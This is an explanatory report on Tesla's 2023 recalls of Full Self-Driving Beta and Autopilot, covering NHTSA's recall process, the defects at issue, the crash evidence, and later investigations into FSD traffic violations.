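# Tesla's 2023 Recalls of Full Self-Driving Beta and Autopilot

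## How US vehicle recalls work and what Tesla's two systems do

In 2023 Tesla issued two recalls of its driver-assistance software. The first, on 15 February, covered 362,758 cars in which Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta) could break traffic rules at intersections and mishandle changes in speed limit. The second, on 12 December, covered 2,031,220 cars in which Autopilot, an older and simpler system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, had pressed for both. Tesla addressed each with an over-the-air update, which installs new software wirelessly, without a visit to a workshop.

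### Level 2 and the driver's job

Both systems are Level 2 on the driving automation scale from SAE, a society of automotive engineers. The scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere, with no human driver). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), an order about crash reports, describes the levels in between. A Level 1 system helps with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system can do both at once in some circumstances, but the human driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". A Level 3 system does all of the driving in certain circumstances, and the human only has to be ready to take over on request.

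Level 2 and Level 3 differ in who watches the road, not in how well the car drives. A car that crosses a whole city without a mistake is still at Level 2 if its maker relies on the driver to catch mistakes. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver watches the road, steps in when needed and remains responsible. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the filing for the December recall, describes the driver as the operator of the vehicle, with hands on the wheel at all times.

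Supervising a machine that steers well is an awkward job for a person because, unlike someone who is steering, the supervisor can look away from the road for a while and usually nothing happens. When NHTSA deepened its inquiry into Autopilot in 2022, it aimed partly to understand how the system might add to such human risks by weakening the driver's supervision, according to the agency's *EA22002 Close Resume*.

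### Autopilot and FSD Beta

Autopilot is two functions running together. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control matches the speed of the car in front, and Autosteer keeps the car in the middle of its lane (Electrek, *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription*, 2026). NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) uses the name Autopilot only when both are on. Cruise control can also run alone, so a driver can wrongly believe that the car is steering too, an error called mode confusion.

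Tesla intends Autopilot for controlled-access highways, which have ramps for entering and leaving and no crossroads, but the car never restricted its use to them. Tesla's December repairs included extra checks for drivers who use Autosteer on other roads, which would have been mostly unnecessary if the car had refused to engage it there.

FSD Beta is Tesla's system for city streets, and the technical name for its main feature is Autosteer on City Streets. It drives through junctions with traffic lights and stop signs, makes turns, changes lanes and adjusts its speed to the signs it detects. NHTSA's complaint in February concerned four such manoeuvres. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), owners received FSD Beta in a later software release rather than at the factory, and before first using it they had to agree to supervise it constantly. "Beta" means software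 that is still being tested, and Tesla later renamed the product FSD (Supervised).

The driver's duty is the same under both systems. It is probably harder to carry out under FSD Beta, because city streets have cross traffic and pedestrians, and the driver may have only a moment to notice that the car is about to do the wrong thing.

Tesla stopped including Autopilot with new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America in January 2026. Buyers still get cruise control, but they must pay $99 a month for FSD (Supervised) if they want the car to keep its lane. Existing owners keep what came with their cars, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot*, so the change does not remove Autopilot from the cars recalled in 2023.

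### How the car checks on the driver

A Level 2 system depends on an attentive driver, so the car needs a way to check for attention. Tesla's older method measures torque, the turning force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel, and the car warns the driver if it detects too little for too long. Tesla added a second method in 2021, but Electrek describes torque as still the primary one. Torque is an indirect measure of attention, because a hand resting on the wheel can supply enough of it while the driver looks away, and a driver who is watching the road with a very light grip may still get a warning.

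The second method is a cabin camera above the rear-view mirror, which can detect that a driver is not paying attention and trigger an audible alert. It checks attention more directly than wheel torque does, but many cars do not have one. Tesla began fitting the camera in 2017, at first only in the Model 3, and began using it for driver monitoring in May 2021, as Teslarati reported. The December recall included Model S cars from as early as October 2012 and Model X cars from as early as September 2015. The early cars in both lines have no cabin camera, so they rely on wheel torque to check the driver. Tesla therefore wrote in its filing that the new controls would vary with the car's hardware.

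NHTSA had doubts about both methods well before the recall. In August 2022, the agency sent Tesla a nine-page letter about the camera's role in keeping drivers engaged, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Seeks Information From Tesla on In-Car Camera in Autopilot Probe* (2022). It also asked for evidence justifying how long a driver could keep both hands off the wheel before a warning.

### From complaint to recall

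US recall law dates back to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 and is based on the concept of a safety defect. *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, an NHTSA booklet for car owners, gives the act's definitions. A defect can lie in a vehicle's "performance, construction, a component, or material", and it calls for a recall when it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. Risks that come from a vehicle's design also count, so a system that works as its engineers intended can still be defective. In the December recall, the complaint was that Autopilot's attention checks were too weak even when they worked.

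NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) looks for defects using complaints from the public, of which there were 75,267 in 2019, and the reports of deaths, injuries and warranty claims that manufacturers must file. ODI had a staff of more than 90 when it described its methods in *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020).

The Standing General Order has been a further source of information on driver-assistance systems since June 2021. The companies it lists must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or involved a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The 30-second window includes crashes where the driver switched the system off by grabbing the wheel just before impact. Under the version in force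 since June 2025, companies must file these reports within five days or risk a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA does not adjust these crash counts for the number of cars on the road or the miles they travel, as it warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data also learns of crashes that other manufacturers would miss. A high count may therefore reflect a large fleet and good telemetry as much as a dangerous system.

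ODI staff rank each suspected problem by how often it occurs, how much harm it can do and how easily a driver would notice it. If the evidence is strong enough, they open a preliminary evaluation. The investigator asks the manufacturer for technical documents and records of claims and incidents, then analyses the reply. ODI opened its preliminary evaluation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021, in response to eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on.

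If questions remain, ODI upgrades the case to an engineering analysis. At this stage it can commission tests and surveys, use NHTSA's vehicle research centre, and ask other manufacturers for information to compare. ODI upgraded its Autopilot case on 8 June 2022. Its staff tried out the cars, looked at data from rival systems and brought in the agency's specialists in human factors, the study of how people behave around machines.

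NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. In the Autopilot case, the first stage took almost ten months and the second took more than 22, ending in April 2024, when the agency set out its findings in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Other investigations have also run late. An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that ODI had missed its time targets for all five types of investigation the audit examined.

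If ODI finds a safety defect and the manufacturer has not acted, it can put the case to a panel of experts from across the agency and then send a formal letter requesting a recall. The two sides usually reach an agreement before then. Between 16 October and 4 December 2023, NHTSA and Tesla met several times to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions about Autopilot and the software Tesla proposed in response. Tesla decided to recall the cars on 5 December. The February recall took less time. NHTSA raised its concerns about FSD Beta on 25 January, during its regular exchanges with the company, and asked for a recall notice, which Tesla filed three weeks later.

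That notice is called the Part 573 report, after a part of the federal regulations. A manufacturer must file it within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. The report describes the defect, the risk, the vehicles and the remedy, meaning the repair the manufacturer commits to. The manufacturer must then notify owners within 60 days. Tesla planned to send its letters on 15 April 2023 and 10 February 2024, 59 and 60 days after filing. Over-the-air repairs can reach owners before the letters do. Tesla expected to start sending the December software on or shortly after the day it filed, so some owners could have had the repair about two months before the letter.

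The remedy is free to the owner of any vehicle up to 15 years old. Under § 30120 of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer may choose to repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation. It will nearly always prefer the repair. But if it does not repair the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or give the refund. Doing that for two million cars would be ruinously expensive, so it matters a great deal whether a repair counts as adequate.

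Afterwards the manufacturer reports its progress for eight consecutive quarters and then once a year for three years, under section 30118 of the same title, the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. (NHTSA's 2020 guide gives six quarters; Congress set the longer schedule in 2021.) NHTSA publishes the completion rates, which measure the share of recalled cars that have received the remedy. This is useful when owners have to book a workshop visit, because many never do. It is less useful for software that arrives automatically, and it doesn't measure whether the remedy works in either case.

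NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether a recall covered the right vehicles and whether its remedy was adequate. The query can lead to a wider recall or a different repair. NHTSA opened one into the Autopilot recall on 25 April 2024.

### What "voluntary" means

Tesla described both recalls as voluntary, although NHTSA had asked for them. In this context, "voluntary" means only that the government has not ordered the recall. Tesla said in both filings that it did not agree with the agency's analysis.

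Section 30118 provides two routes to a recall. Under the first, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify the government and the owners. Under the second, the Secretary of Transportation, whose powers NHTSA exercises, finds the defect and orders the manufacturer to act. Recalls under the first route are voluntary in the sense that Tesla used, even when the manufacturer acted only because NHTSA urged it to. NHTSA calls these "influenced recalls" and handles them like any other. Tesla's disagreement with NHTSA therefore did not reduce its obligations to its customers. The disagreement also seems inconsistent with the rest of the two forms in which it appears, where Tesla gave the share of recalled cars with the defect as 100 per cent.

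If Tesla had refused, NHTSA could have made an initial decision that the cars were defective, sent the company its evidence and published a notice. Tesla and anyone else with an interest could have argued against that decision. The agency could then have made a final decision and ordered a recall, which Tesla could have challenged in federal court. NHTSA tells car owners that it bears the burden of proof in such a case. If a court had suspended the order, Tesla would not have had to repair the cars free of charge during the suspension.

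So both sides have reasons to settle. The agency gets vehicles repaired without years of litigation, and the company avoids an official finding against its product. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations. But when the two sides settle, the manufacturer drafts the description of the defect and designs the remedy, and NHTSA has to judge afterwards whether the remedy was enough.

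### When a software update is a recall

The law requires a recall to include notice and a remedy, but the vehicle need not return to the manufacturer. NHTSA tells drivers in a consumer alert that if a problem presents an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must file a recall and fix it for free, whether the problem is mechanical, electrical or "governed by software." The Standing General Order also classifies the software of a Level 2 system as motor vehicle equipment under the 1966 act.

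Tesla also sends its cars updates that have nothing to do with defects, and these may look much the same to the owner on the screen as recall updates. But a recall also involves a public filing that names the defect, a letter to every owner and years of progress reports, and it can lead to a recall query. A manufacturer that repairs a safety defect in an ordinary update avoids all of that, which is why NHTSA cares whether an update is labeled a recall. When NHTSA opened its query into the Autopilot recall, it asked, among other things, why Tesla had left certain later updates out of the recall.

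## The February 2023 recall of Full Self-Driving Beta

Recall 23V-085 covered every car that had FSD Beta or was waiting to install it. The cars were Model S, X, 3 and Y vehicles built between September 2016 and January 2023. Fortune (2023) called the recall the most serious action yet against Tesla. NHTSA was already investigating Autopilot, but its complaint about FSD Beta concerned how the car drove rather than how closely the driver was watching.

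### The four faults

FSD Beta could drive through or turn at some intersections on what Tesla called a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for a while and will soon turn red. NHTSA's *Full Self-Driving Software May Cause Crash* (2023), the letter acknowledging the recall, states that the car could do this "without due caution". A car that is too close to stop in time is right to go through on yellow, but one that enters late may still be crossing when drivers on the other road get a green light. The supervising driver also has little time to correct the mistake. At 40 mph a car covers almost 60 feet a second, so a driver who waits to see whether it will brake may soon be too close to stop.

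Tesla and NHTSA described the fault at stop signs differently. In its recall filing, Tesla referred to "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", particularly when nobody else was at the intersection. By Tesla's account, the car stopped, but so briefly that it might not have seemed to. NHTSA wrote that the car could enter the intersection without coming to a complete stop. A full stop gives both the system and the driver time to check again for a cyclist or a child who was hidden by a parked van. If the car shortens its stop because it has detected nobody, they lose that chance to notice someone the system missed.

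Tesla had already recalled FSD Beta over stop signs in early 2022. Recall 22V-037 covered 53,822 cars with a feature that let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The feature worked only on slow roads, and only when the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla had built it on purpose, and the recall remedy was an update that switched it off.

NHTSA's description of the 2023 complaint is consistent with the earlier fault having returned. Tesla's is consistent with a new problem, in which the car no longer rolled through stop signs by design but made very short stops. Fixing that would require tuning rather than deleting a feature. Neither the filing nor NHTSA's letter contains speed measurements that would show which reading is correct. The earlier recall set a precedent because Tesla had recalled cars over a Level 2 system that broke a traffic rule,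 even though the driver was responsible for supervising it. The second recall covered nearly seven times as many cars.

FSD Beta adjusted its speed to the limit signs it detected and to an offset, a margin that the driver could set. NHTSA objected that the system might respond too little to a change in the limit and might not adequately account for a driver's choice to exceed it. For example, a driver might have chosen an offset of 10 mph on a road where the limit drops from 45 to 25 at the edge of a town. If the car misses the new sign, it continues at 55. If it reads the sign but keeps the whole offset, it slows only to 35, which is still fast for a street with people crossing. A driver can easily overlook these speed faults because the car makes no sudden movement.

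The remaining fault, according to NHTSA, was that the car could go straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane. Tesla described this more mildly, as a lane change out of the turn-only lane to continue straight. Either way, the car goes straight when other drivers expect it to turn. A driver going straight in the next lane may find the Tesla alongside on the far side of the intersection, where there may be room for only one of them. If the Tesla is in a left-turn lane, an oncoming driver may start a left turn across its path. The person supervising the Tesla may not realise what it is doing until it fails to turn.

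### "Unsafe" or against custom

Tesla wrote that in "certain rare circumstances" FSD Beta "could potentially infringe upon local traffic laws or customs". NHTSA wrote that the system might allow the car to "act unsafe around intersections".

The word "customs" partly fits the stop-sign fault. Traffic law generally requires a complete stop without saying how long it should last, so how brief a stop can be depends partly on local habit. The word fits the other three faults much less well, because speed limits and turn-only arrows are legal requirements.

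NHTSA also gave a reason to care about traffic violations themselves, writing that software that lets a car exceed the speed limit or cross an intersection "in an unlawful or unpredictable manner" makes a crash more likely. This seems the better way to think about the defect. Traffic rules are useful in large part because they let people predict what a car will do next, so a car that breaks them can be dangerous even when it steers accurately and has detected everything around it.

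The two sides disagreed less about the driver's role than their wording suggests. Tesla tied the risk of a collision to cases where the driver does not intervene, but it also wrote that the car might break a rule "before some drivers may intervene", conceding that drivers would sometimes act too late. Isidore's CNN story, *Tesla recalling nearly 363,000 vehicles equipped with ‘Full Self-Driving’*, went further and reported that the risk existed even when the driver was paying attention and ready to take over.

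If an attentive driver can always catch the system's errors, one could argue that the car is dangerous only to the extent that its driver is careless. But when the car gives too little warning for the driver to react, making the driver legally responsible does not prevent the crash.

### Three weeks from request to filing

NHTSA raised all four situations when it asked Tesla for a recall on 25 January 2023. Over the following days, the agency met Tesla numerous times to discuss its concerns and Tesla's proposed software changes. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis, but on 7 February it decided on a recall "out of an abundance of caution". It filed the report on 15 February, and NHTSA announced the recall the next day.

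Tesla knew of no injuries or deaths that might be related to the four faults. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be, dated between May 2019 and September 2022. Neither number is a good measure of how often the faults occurred. An owner whose car runs a late yellow light has nothing broken to repair, so warranty claims would miss nearly all such events. Some of the 18 claims may also be about something else, since the earliest came more than a year before Tesla first released FSD Beta to customers in October 2020.

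Tesla called the circumstances rare but gave no rate, such as violations per thousand miles or per thousand stop signs. NHTSA gave none in its letter either. The public case for the recall therefore rests on what the car could do and why that is dangerous, with almost no information about how often it happened.

### The update

In its filing, Tesla promised an update "in the coming weeks" that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers". Tesla did not say how the car's behaviour would change at a yellow light or a stop sign. NHTSA replied that the filing lacked a required description of the programme for remedying the defect, and told Tesla to submit an amended report.

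NHTSA also reminded Tesla that a manufacturer that has reported a safety defect may not sell vehicles or equipment with that defect until it has fixed them. This may be why Tesla paused the rollout of FSD Beta while it prepared the update. Owners who had signed up for the system but had not yet received it had to wait, while those who already had it could keep using the uncorrected version.

The repair was included in software version 2022.45.10 and all later versions, according to Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*. Despite the "2022" in the number, Tesla began sending this version to customers in March 2023. It was also a major upgrade, called FSD Beta 11.3, that extended the city-streets software to highways. A comparison of crashes or complaints before and after the update would therefore have measured the combined effect of the repair and the highway change.

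Although Tesla disputed the agency's analysis, its letter to owners begins by stating that the company "has decided" that a safety defect exists in the cars. Federal rules prescribe that sentence, so it is weak evidence of what Tesla believed. Tesla told owners no more about the repair than it had told NHTSA, which was that the update would improve certain manoeuvres in specific conditions.

Although the repair was delivered over the air, Tesla asked owners to check the version number on the touchscreen and, if it was too old, to tap a yellow clock icon and accept the pending update, which would take 20 to 60 minutes. Most evidently installed it. *Full self-driving software may cause crash*, an entry in an unofficial recall database, gives a completion rate of 96.5 per cent, which would leave about 12,700 cars without the repair.

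This is a very high rate for a recall, but it measures only whether the new software was installed. Neither Tesla's filing nor its letter to owners describes a test that the software had to pass.

### Musk's objection to the word "recall"

As soon as the recall became public, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that using the word "recall" for an over-the-air update was "anachronistic and just flat wrong".

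The legal term "recall" applies regardless of how the repair reaches the car. Musk was right, though, that the word is misleading in ordinary speech, because it suggests that owners had to take 362,758 cars back, and none of them did.

Recall notices also matter when the repair is wireless. In the February recall, some weeks passed between the announcement and the first updates, while cars with four known faults remained on the road. Drivers who had heard about the recall knew to watch the car closely at yellow lights and in turn lanes. Owners who had ignored the pending update had a reason to install it. If Tesla had updated the cars without an announcement, drivers would have learned of the faults only after they were fixed, if at all.

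### Red lights and oncoming lanes: the 2025 investigation

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE25012) into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covered an estimated 2,882,566 cars, about eight times as many as the recall, and included both FSD Beta and its successor, FSD (Supervised). NHTSA counted 58 incidents in the opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Fourteen were crashes or fires, and 23 people had been injured. NHTSA knew of no deaths.

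Most of the reports fell into three groups. Some described more than one violation, so the rows below overlap and do not add up to 58.

| What the car reportedly did | Crash reports from companies | Complaints | Media reports | One of the 2023 faults? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through, or failed to respond properly to, a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 | No |
| Entered an oncoming lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 | No |
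| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a lane for going straight | 4 | 6 | 1 | Partly |

Going straight from a turn-only lane is the only behaviour that clearly matches a fault from 2023. It accounts for some of the 11 reports in the smallest group, but NHTSA did not say how many. The others involved turning from a lane meant for going straight.

In some of the red-light cases NHTSA found, the car apparently came to a complete stop at the red light and then drove into the intersection anyway, so these were not just cases of entering too late on a stale yellow. In all six red-light crash reports, the car collided with other vehicles in the intersection, and four of those crashes caused injuries.

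Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had since taken action at that intersection. If Tesla's change applied only there, it would not help at other intersections with the same unusual features.

Supervision is harder in these cases than in most of the 2023 cases. A driver stopped at a red light has little reason to expect the car to start moving. NHTSA also noted that some cars moved into an oncoming lane with little notice or opportunity for the driver to intervene. Its investigators therefore set out to learn whether the unexpected manoeuvres prevent drivers from supervising the car, and whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

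NHTSA did not mention the 2023 recall in the document that opened PE25012, which is not a recall query. The turn-lane reports show that a behaviour named in the recall was still happening, or happening again, but not that the 2023 update failed.

One reason is that Tesla had replaced much of the software in between. In version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, a neural network trained on video clips made most of the driving decisions on city streets. Programmers had previously written much of that behaviour as explicit code. A rule that Tesla added in March 2023 to prevent errors in turn lanes may not have survived in any recognisable form. The update may have worked well for a year before the fault returned with the new system, or it may have made little difference from the start. The reports in PE25012 are compatible with both.

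The much larger fleet would also produce more reports. In a letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly miles driven with FSD on, which it would need to account for this. It also asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for Tesla's assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time.

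By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Complaints had risen from 44 two months earlier, though news of the investigation may have prompted some owners to write in. NHTSA had also added violations at railway crossings to the alleged defect. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that in June 2025 a car using FSD drove onto the tracks in Pennsylvania, and a freight train hit it a few minutes after the people inside got out.

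NHTSA required Tesla to say, for every software change related to the alleged defect, whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons. This question relates to the earlier argument over the word "recall". The agency also asked how Tesla decides that a feature is mature enough to lose the "beta" label.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. That month, Tesla told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could review about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla was also answering two other large requests from the agency. NHTSA moved most of the deadlines to 23 February and later granted further extensions. The last deadline, for details of individual crashes, was 17 April.

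An agreement between NHTSA and Tesla in March may limit what the investigation can reveal about the 2023 recall. When NHTSA extended the deadline to 13 April for Tesla's answers about its tests and software changes, it noted that they would cover only FSD (Supervised). The 2023 repair changed FSD Beta, so Tesla could leave out both the repair and any evidence of how well it had worked.

NHTSA is separately investigating how FSD performs in glare, fog and other poor visibility. In March 2026, it moved that case to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

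In early September 2026, PE25012 was still a preliminary evaluation, according to Sina, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall. The agency's eight-month target for this stage had passed in June.

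## The crash evidence behind the December 2023 Autopilot recall

The Autopilot case began with a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. Between January 2018 and July 2021, eleven Teslas drove into scenes where first responders were working and hit vehicles there, injuring 17 people and killing one. Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes with emergency lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021). Such markings are meant to catch a driver's eye from a distance.

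NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE21-020 in August 2021, covering an estimated 765,000 cars. The agency set out to examine how well the cars detected obstacles and how they monitored and enforced the driver's attention. The recall came out of the work on driver attention.

### Drivers who passed the attention check

By the time NHTSA upgraded the case to engineering analysis EA22-002 in June 2022, ODI had dropped one of the original crashes and added six others, for a total of sixteen. In the dropped crash, the Tesla had hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with its lights off. All sixteen remaining crashes happened on controlled-access highways, so the cause could not have been drivers using Autopilot on the wrong kind of road.

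NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) states that, in crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. The car's separate collision warning went off in most of the crashes, and the automatic emergency brakes intervened in about half, but too late to prevent the crash.

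ODI had detailed data on the drivers in eleven of these crashes. Based on the cars' monitoring, most of them appeared to be doing what Tesla asked. The cars recorded that all eleven had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all during that final period of Autopilot use.

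ODI found a similar pattern in a wider sample of 191 crashes of various kinds. It excluded 85 because another vehicle or other outside factor had contributed, or because there was too little evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver had failed to intervene when needed or had done so ineffectively. Only 43 of the 106 had logs detailed enough to show where the driver's hands were in the last second before the crash, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel.

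NHTSA said in 2022 that misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly when the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable. So even if a driver who ignores a fire engine for eight seconds is misusing the car, as Tesla could argue, the system may still be defective. By that reasoning, the maker of a Level 2 system has to plan for the ways people supervise it badly.

### How ODI sorted 956 crashes

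Over the next year ODI extended its review to 956 crashes, reported up to the end of August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been on during or shortly before the crash. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, investigators studied onboard video, data logs and event data recorders, which save a car's speed, braking and steering around the moment of a crash. For 510 later crashes, reported under the Standing General Order, they worked mainly from Tesla's written descriptions and had video and logs for only some. NHTSA reported that the later crashes supported similar conclusions, but this evidence deserves less weight because so much of it was written by the company under investigation.

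ODI found 467 crashes that fell into three patterns and set aside the other 489.

| Pattern | Detailed review | Later review | All crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of traction | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver overrode Autosteer by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside | 195 | 294 | 489 | 16 |

ODI set aside some crashes because it lacked data, blamed another vehicle, found that Autopilot was not in use, or judged the crash unrelated to the case, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The excluded crashes include 75 involving FSD Beta.

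ODI's table lists 29 fatal crashes, but not all of them can be counted as fatal Autopilot crashes. In seven, Autopilot was not fully on or the crash was unrelated to it. Another vehicle was at fault in four, four more were indeterminate, and one involved FSD Beta. The remaining 13 crashes were all frontal impacts and killed 14 people. NHTSA wrote "at least 13", which is sensible because some of the indeterminate crashes might belong in this group.

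Frontal impacts made up 32 per cent of the crashes in the detailed review but 13 per cent of those in the later one. The drop is poor evidence that the cars had improved, because ODI assembled the two sets of crashes differently.

### What an attentive driver would have seen

A severe frontal impact usually requires two failures. The car's software does not detect or respond to an obstacle, and the driver, who is responsible for catching such failures, is not paying attention. Without braking, the car hits the obstacle at close to full speed.

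ODI could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed review. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of those crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for ten seconds or more. The time was between two and five seconds in 42 crashes and less than two seconds in 8.

Five seconds is enough time to stop from highway speed. At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 metres (510 feet) in that time. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², the car travels 47 metres before the brakes go on and 70 metres after. It stops in about 117 metres, with almost 40 to spare.

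By the same arithmetic, a driver at 70 mph needs about 3.7 seconds' notice to stop before a stationary obstacle, so braking alone would have prevented only some of the crashes in the two-to-five-second group if they happened at that speed. With two seconds' notice, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 62 mph unless the driver could steer around it. An attentive driver could have made even the fastest-developing crashes less severe, as NHTSA argued, but the difference may be small at highway speed.

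In the 135 incidents where ODI could establish the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than one second before impact or not at all, and 78 per cent steered that late or not at all. ODI found late or absent reactions across every version of Tesla's hardware, so the problem was not limited to the older cars without a cabin camera.

In March 2023, for example, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in North Carolina struck and seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. In a fatal crash that July, another Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. ODI concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

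These figures cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time. They cannot show how often people stop paying attention with Autopilot on, or whether they do so more often than people driving unaided. NHTSA's case does not depend on that comparison, because the drivers who crashed had met Tesla's own criteria for an engaged driver. The criteria are too weak if a driver can meet them and still miss a truck across the road.

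### Skids and accidental overrides

In the traction crashes, the car began to slide while Autosteer was on in a low-grip environment such as a wet road. Once it lost its lane centring, it generally left the lane almost at once and often hit a barrier. These 145 crashes are the weakest evidence of inattention, because a car can also slide off a wet road while a careful driver is steering. NHTSA objected more to the car letting drivers switch on Autosteer in such conditions, even though Tesla recommended against it.

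The override crashes involve mode confusion. If a driver turned the wheel with enough force, Autosteer switched off but Traffic-Aware Cruise Control stayed on. The car kept its speed, so it still felt as though Autopilot was driving, but nothing was keeping it in its lane. In the cases ODI identified, the driver seemed to have switched Autosteer off by accident or without realising it.

A driver in that position has very little time to notice. At 70 mph, a car pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane drifts sideways at about half a metre a second. If it has about 0.9 metres of free space on each side, it crosses the line in less than two seconds. Of the 55 override crashes in the detailed review, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. ODI attributed these crashes mainly to the combination of disengaged drivers and the system's design. The design seems to deserve a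 good share of the blame, since a driver can watch the road and still be wrong about whether the car is steering.

### Other makers' systems

ODI had sent questions to twelve other manufacturers in 2021, and its staff tested some rival Level 2 systems on the road. They concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver's attention with a system that would operate in a very wide range of conditions. A lax check might be tolerable in a system that works only on mapped highways, but a system that works almost anywhere needs a strict one.

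Autopilot differed most clearly from the other systems ODI tested in how it responded to manual steering. When a driver tried to adjust the car's path by hand, the wheel resisted, and pushing through the resistance turned Autosteer off. In the other systems, lane centring paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. NHTSA objected that Tesla's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The design probably also contributed to the override crashes, because a brief push on the wheel in a rival car would not have left automated steering off.

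NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", arguing that it suggests the driver is not in control, whereas other companies generally use words such as "assist" or "team", which imply shared work. The argument is plausible, but the agency published no survey or experiment showing how much the name changes what drivers do. It also did not name the rival systems or publish measurements of them, so outsiders cannot tell how much Tesla's system differed from others in the industry.

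### The defect as Tesla filed it

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars with Autosteer, compared with the 830,000 that NHTSA had estimated when it began the engineering analysis. According to the filing, the defect was that in certain circumstances the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

Tesla disputed NHTSA's analysis and wrote that it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, but its description of the risk closely follows that analysis. Tesla listed drivers who are unprepared to intervene, drivers who do not realise Autosteer is off, and drivers who do not recognise conditions in which it may work poorly. These correspond to the frontal, override and traction crashes, respectively.

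Tesla described the problem as misuse by drivers, which its controls might not prevent. NHTSA focused instead on a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and said this gap had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

Tesla also reported nine warranty claims, received between July 2021 and September 2023, that might be related to the defect. ODI had counted 467 crashes, so the number of claims is a poor measure of the problem, as it was in the February recall.

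### The dispute over crash rates

Tesla's broader defence is that Autopilot prevents more harm than it causes. In a court motion, Tesla (2025) argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while making countless others safer, and that punishing manufacturers for the reckless few would lead to more deaths. If so, stricter attention checks could do harm by annoying careful drivers into switching the system off.

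Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot, usually as miles per crash in which an air bag or similar device went off. NHTSA said gaps in Tesla's data leave the true rate uncertain. A car can report a crash only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna survives, and Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off one of these devices. Air bags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-recorded crashes. ODI also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through telematics, the data its cars send back.

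These gaps matter most when someone compares Tesla's figures with national ones. A company that counted only its air-bag crashes and compared them with all police-reported crashes would look more than five times safer than it was. Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids that error but introduces another, because Autopilot is meant for highways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

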